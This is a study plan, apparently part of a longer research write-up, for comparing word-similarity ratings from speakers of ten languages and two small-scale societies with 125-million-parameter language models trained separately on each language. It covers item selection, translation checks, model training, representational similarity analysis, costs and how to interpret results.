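The following plan combines the crossed design with models trained from scratch. It uses similarity ratings because they are much cheaper to collect than brain scans, and because word-similarity ratings differ enough between languages to make a shared-culture effect detectable.

The study recruits speakers of English, Arabic, Mandarin, Turkish, Swahili, Indonesian, Tamil, Vietnamese, Korean and Georgian, each from a different language family. Local research partners find 80 people per language, choosing people who know little English for every group except the English one. They aim for similar ages and levels of schooling across groups. The study also includes 20 Tsimané and 20 Hadza participants, whose societies rarely appear in training text.

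**Items.** Each of the ten language teams proposes nine concepts, so that the list doesn't come entirely from English. The 90 concepts form three sets of 30:

- numbers, times and relatives
- emotions and values
- objects that a photograph can show

Each set has 435 pairs. Twenty people per language read the objects' names and rate the similarity of every pair in one set, and another 20 rate photographs of the objects instead. The Tsimané and Hadza participants rate only the photographs, after practising with other pictures. Before the main study begins, the teams replace any object that a group doesn't recognize.

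Two translators independently translate each word, and a third person resolves disagreements. For each language other than English, 20 bilinguals rate 435 word pairs from the three sets, once in each language, a week apart. Bilingual reviewers then examine words whose ratings shift sharply between languages. They remove mistranslations but keep real differences in meaning, and they do this without seeing any model scores.

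The researchers train five models for each of ten languages. All the models have the same architecture and 125 million parameters, but the five for each language have different random starting points. Each model is trained on text with as much content as a gigabyte of English, written before November 2022 and filtered to remove other languages. If one language has less text, all ten use the smaller amount. The researchers train a second set of models on topic-matched text.

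Models this small can't reliably follow rating instructions, so the researchers measure similarity from the models' internal states. Each model reads 100 sentences containing each word, and the researchers average its states for that word. The cosine between two words' averages gives their similarity. The researchers choose in advance which layer to take the states from, using other words.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares each model's table of similarities with every human group's table. The Korean model processes only Korean text, even when the researchers compare it with Turkish speakers, which avoids the problem of language skill in the brain study. Untrained networks with the same architecture provide the control score.

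At five seconds per rating, the ten main groups and the bilinguals would need about 700 hours in total. Paying them $15 an hour would cost about $10,500, and fieldwork, translation and recruitment would probably cost far more. Training one model on the equivalent of 2 billion English tokens takes roughly four hours on a single modern graphics processor, so training 100 models would take about 400 hours.

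Brain imaging takes much more time and money than collecting ratings. Yang and colleagues report that the English and Chinese sessions for *The Little Prince* lasted about 2.5 hours per person. At that length, scanning 30 people in each of ten languages would take 750 hours, or $375,000 if scanner time costs $500 an hour. It would make sense to collect ratings first and scan people only for comparisons that the ratings leave unclear.

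Pairing ten model languages with ten human groups gives 100 combinations for each set of concepts, and the languages match in 10 of them. The researchers correct the scores for noise and resample whole languages to calculate margins of error. Their analysis also includes terms for language distance and contact, but with ten languages it can detect only strong trends.

| Result | If the match is mostly shared representation | If it is mostly shared culture | If both contribute |
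|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched pairs | About the same as matched pairs | Close to the control | Between the control and matched pairs |
| Advantage of matching | Small for every set | Large for every set | Largest for emotions and values |
| More contact between two groups | Little change | Higher unmatched scores | Somewhat higher unmatched scores |
| Tsimané and Hadza ratings of photographs | About the same fit as other unmatched groups | Close to the control | Above the control but lower than for groups with more contact |

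The clearest evidence against shared representation would be a high score for matched pairs and a score close to the control for unmatched pairs, on concepts that people judge similarly across languages. The agreement between people is essential because if Korean and Turkish speakers disagree about emotions, a Korean model's failure to match Turkish speakers doesn't show that it lacks something universal. But if the two groups agree about numbers and animals and the model matches only Korean speakers, it has failed to capture structure that both groups share.

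The researchers should set a threshold before collecting the data, because a wide margin of error could also make unmatched scores look close to the control. For example, they could require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between unmatched pairs and the control to lie below 0.10. If matched scores are low too, the models are probably too weak to test either explanation.

If the models matched every group except the Tsimané and Hadza, the result would be harder to interpret. If these two groups' ratings were reliable and agreed with those of the other human groups, the mismatch would suggest that the models' success elsewhere depends on cultural contact. If their ratings were unreliable, the task may have been unfamiliar to them, and the researchers would need a better task before drawing a conclusion about the models.
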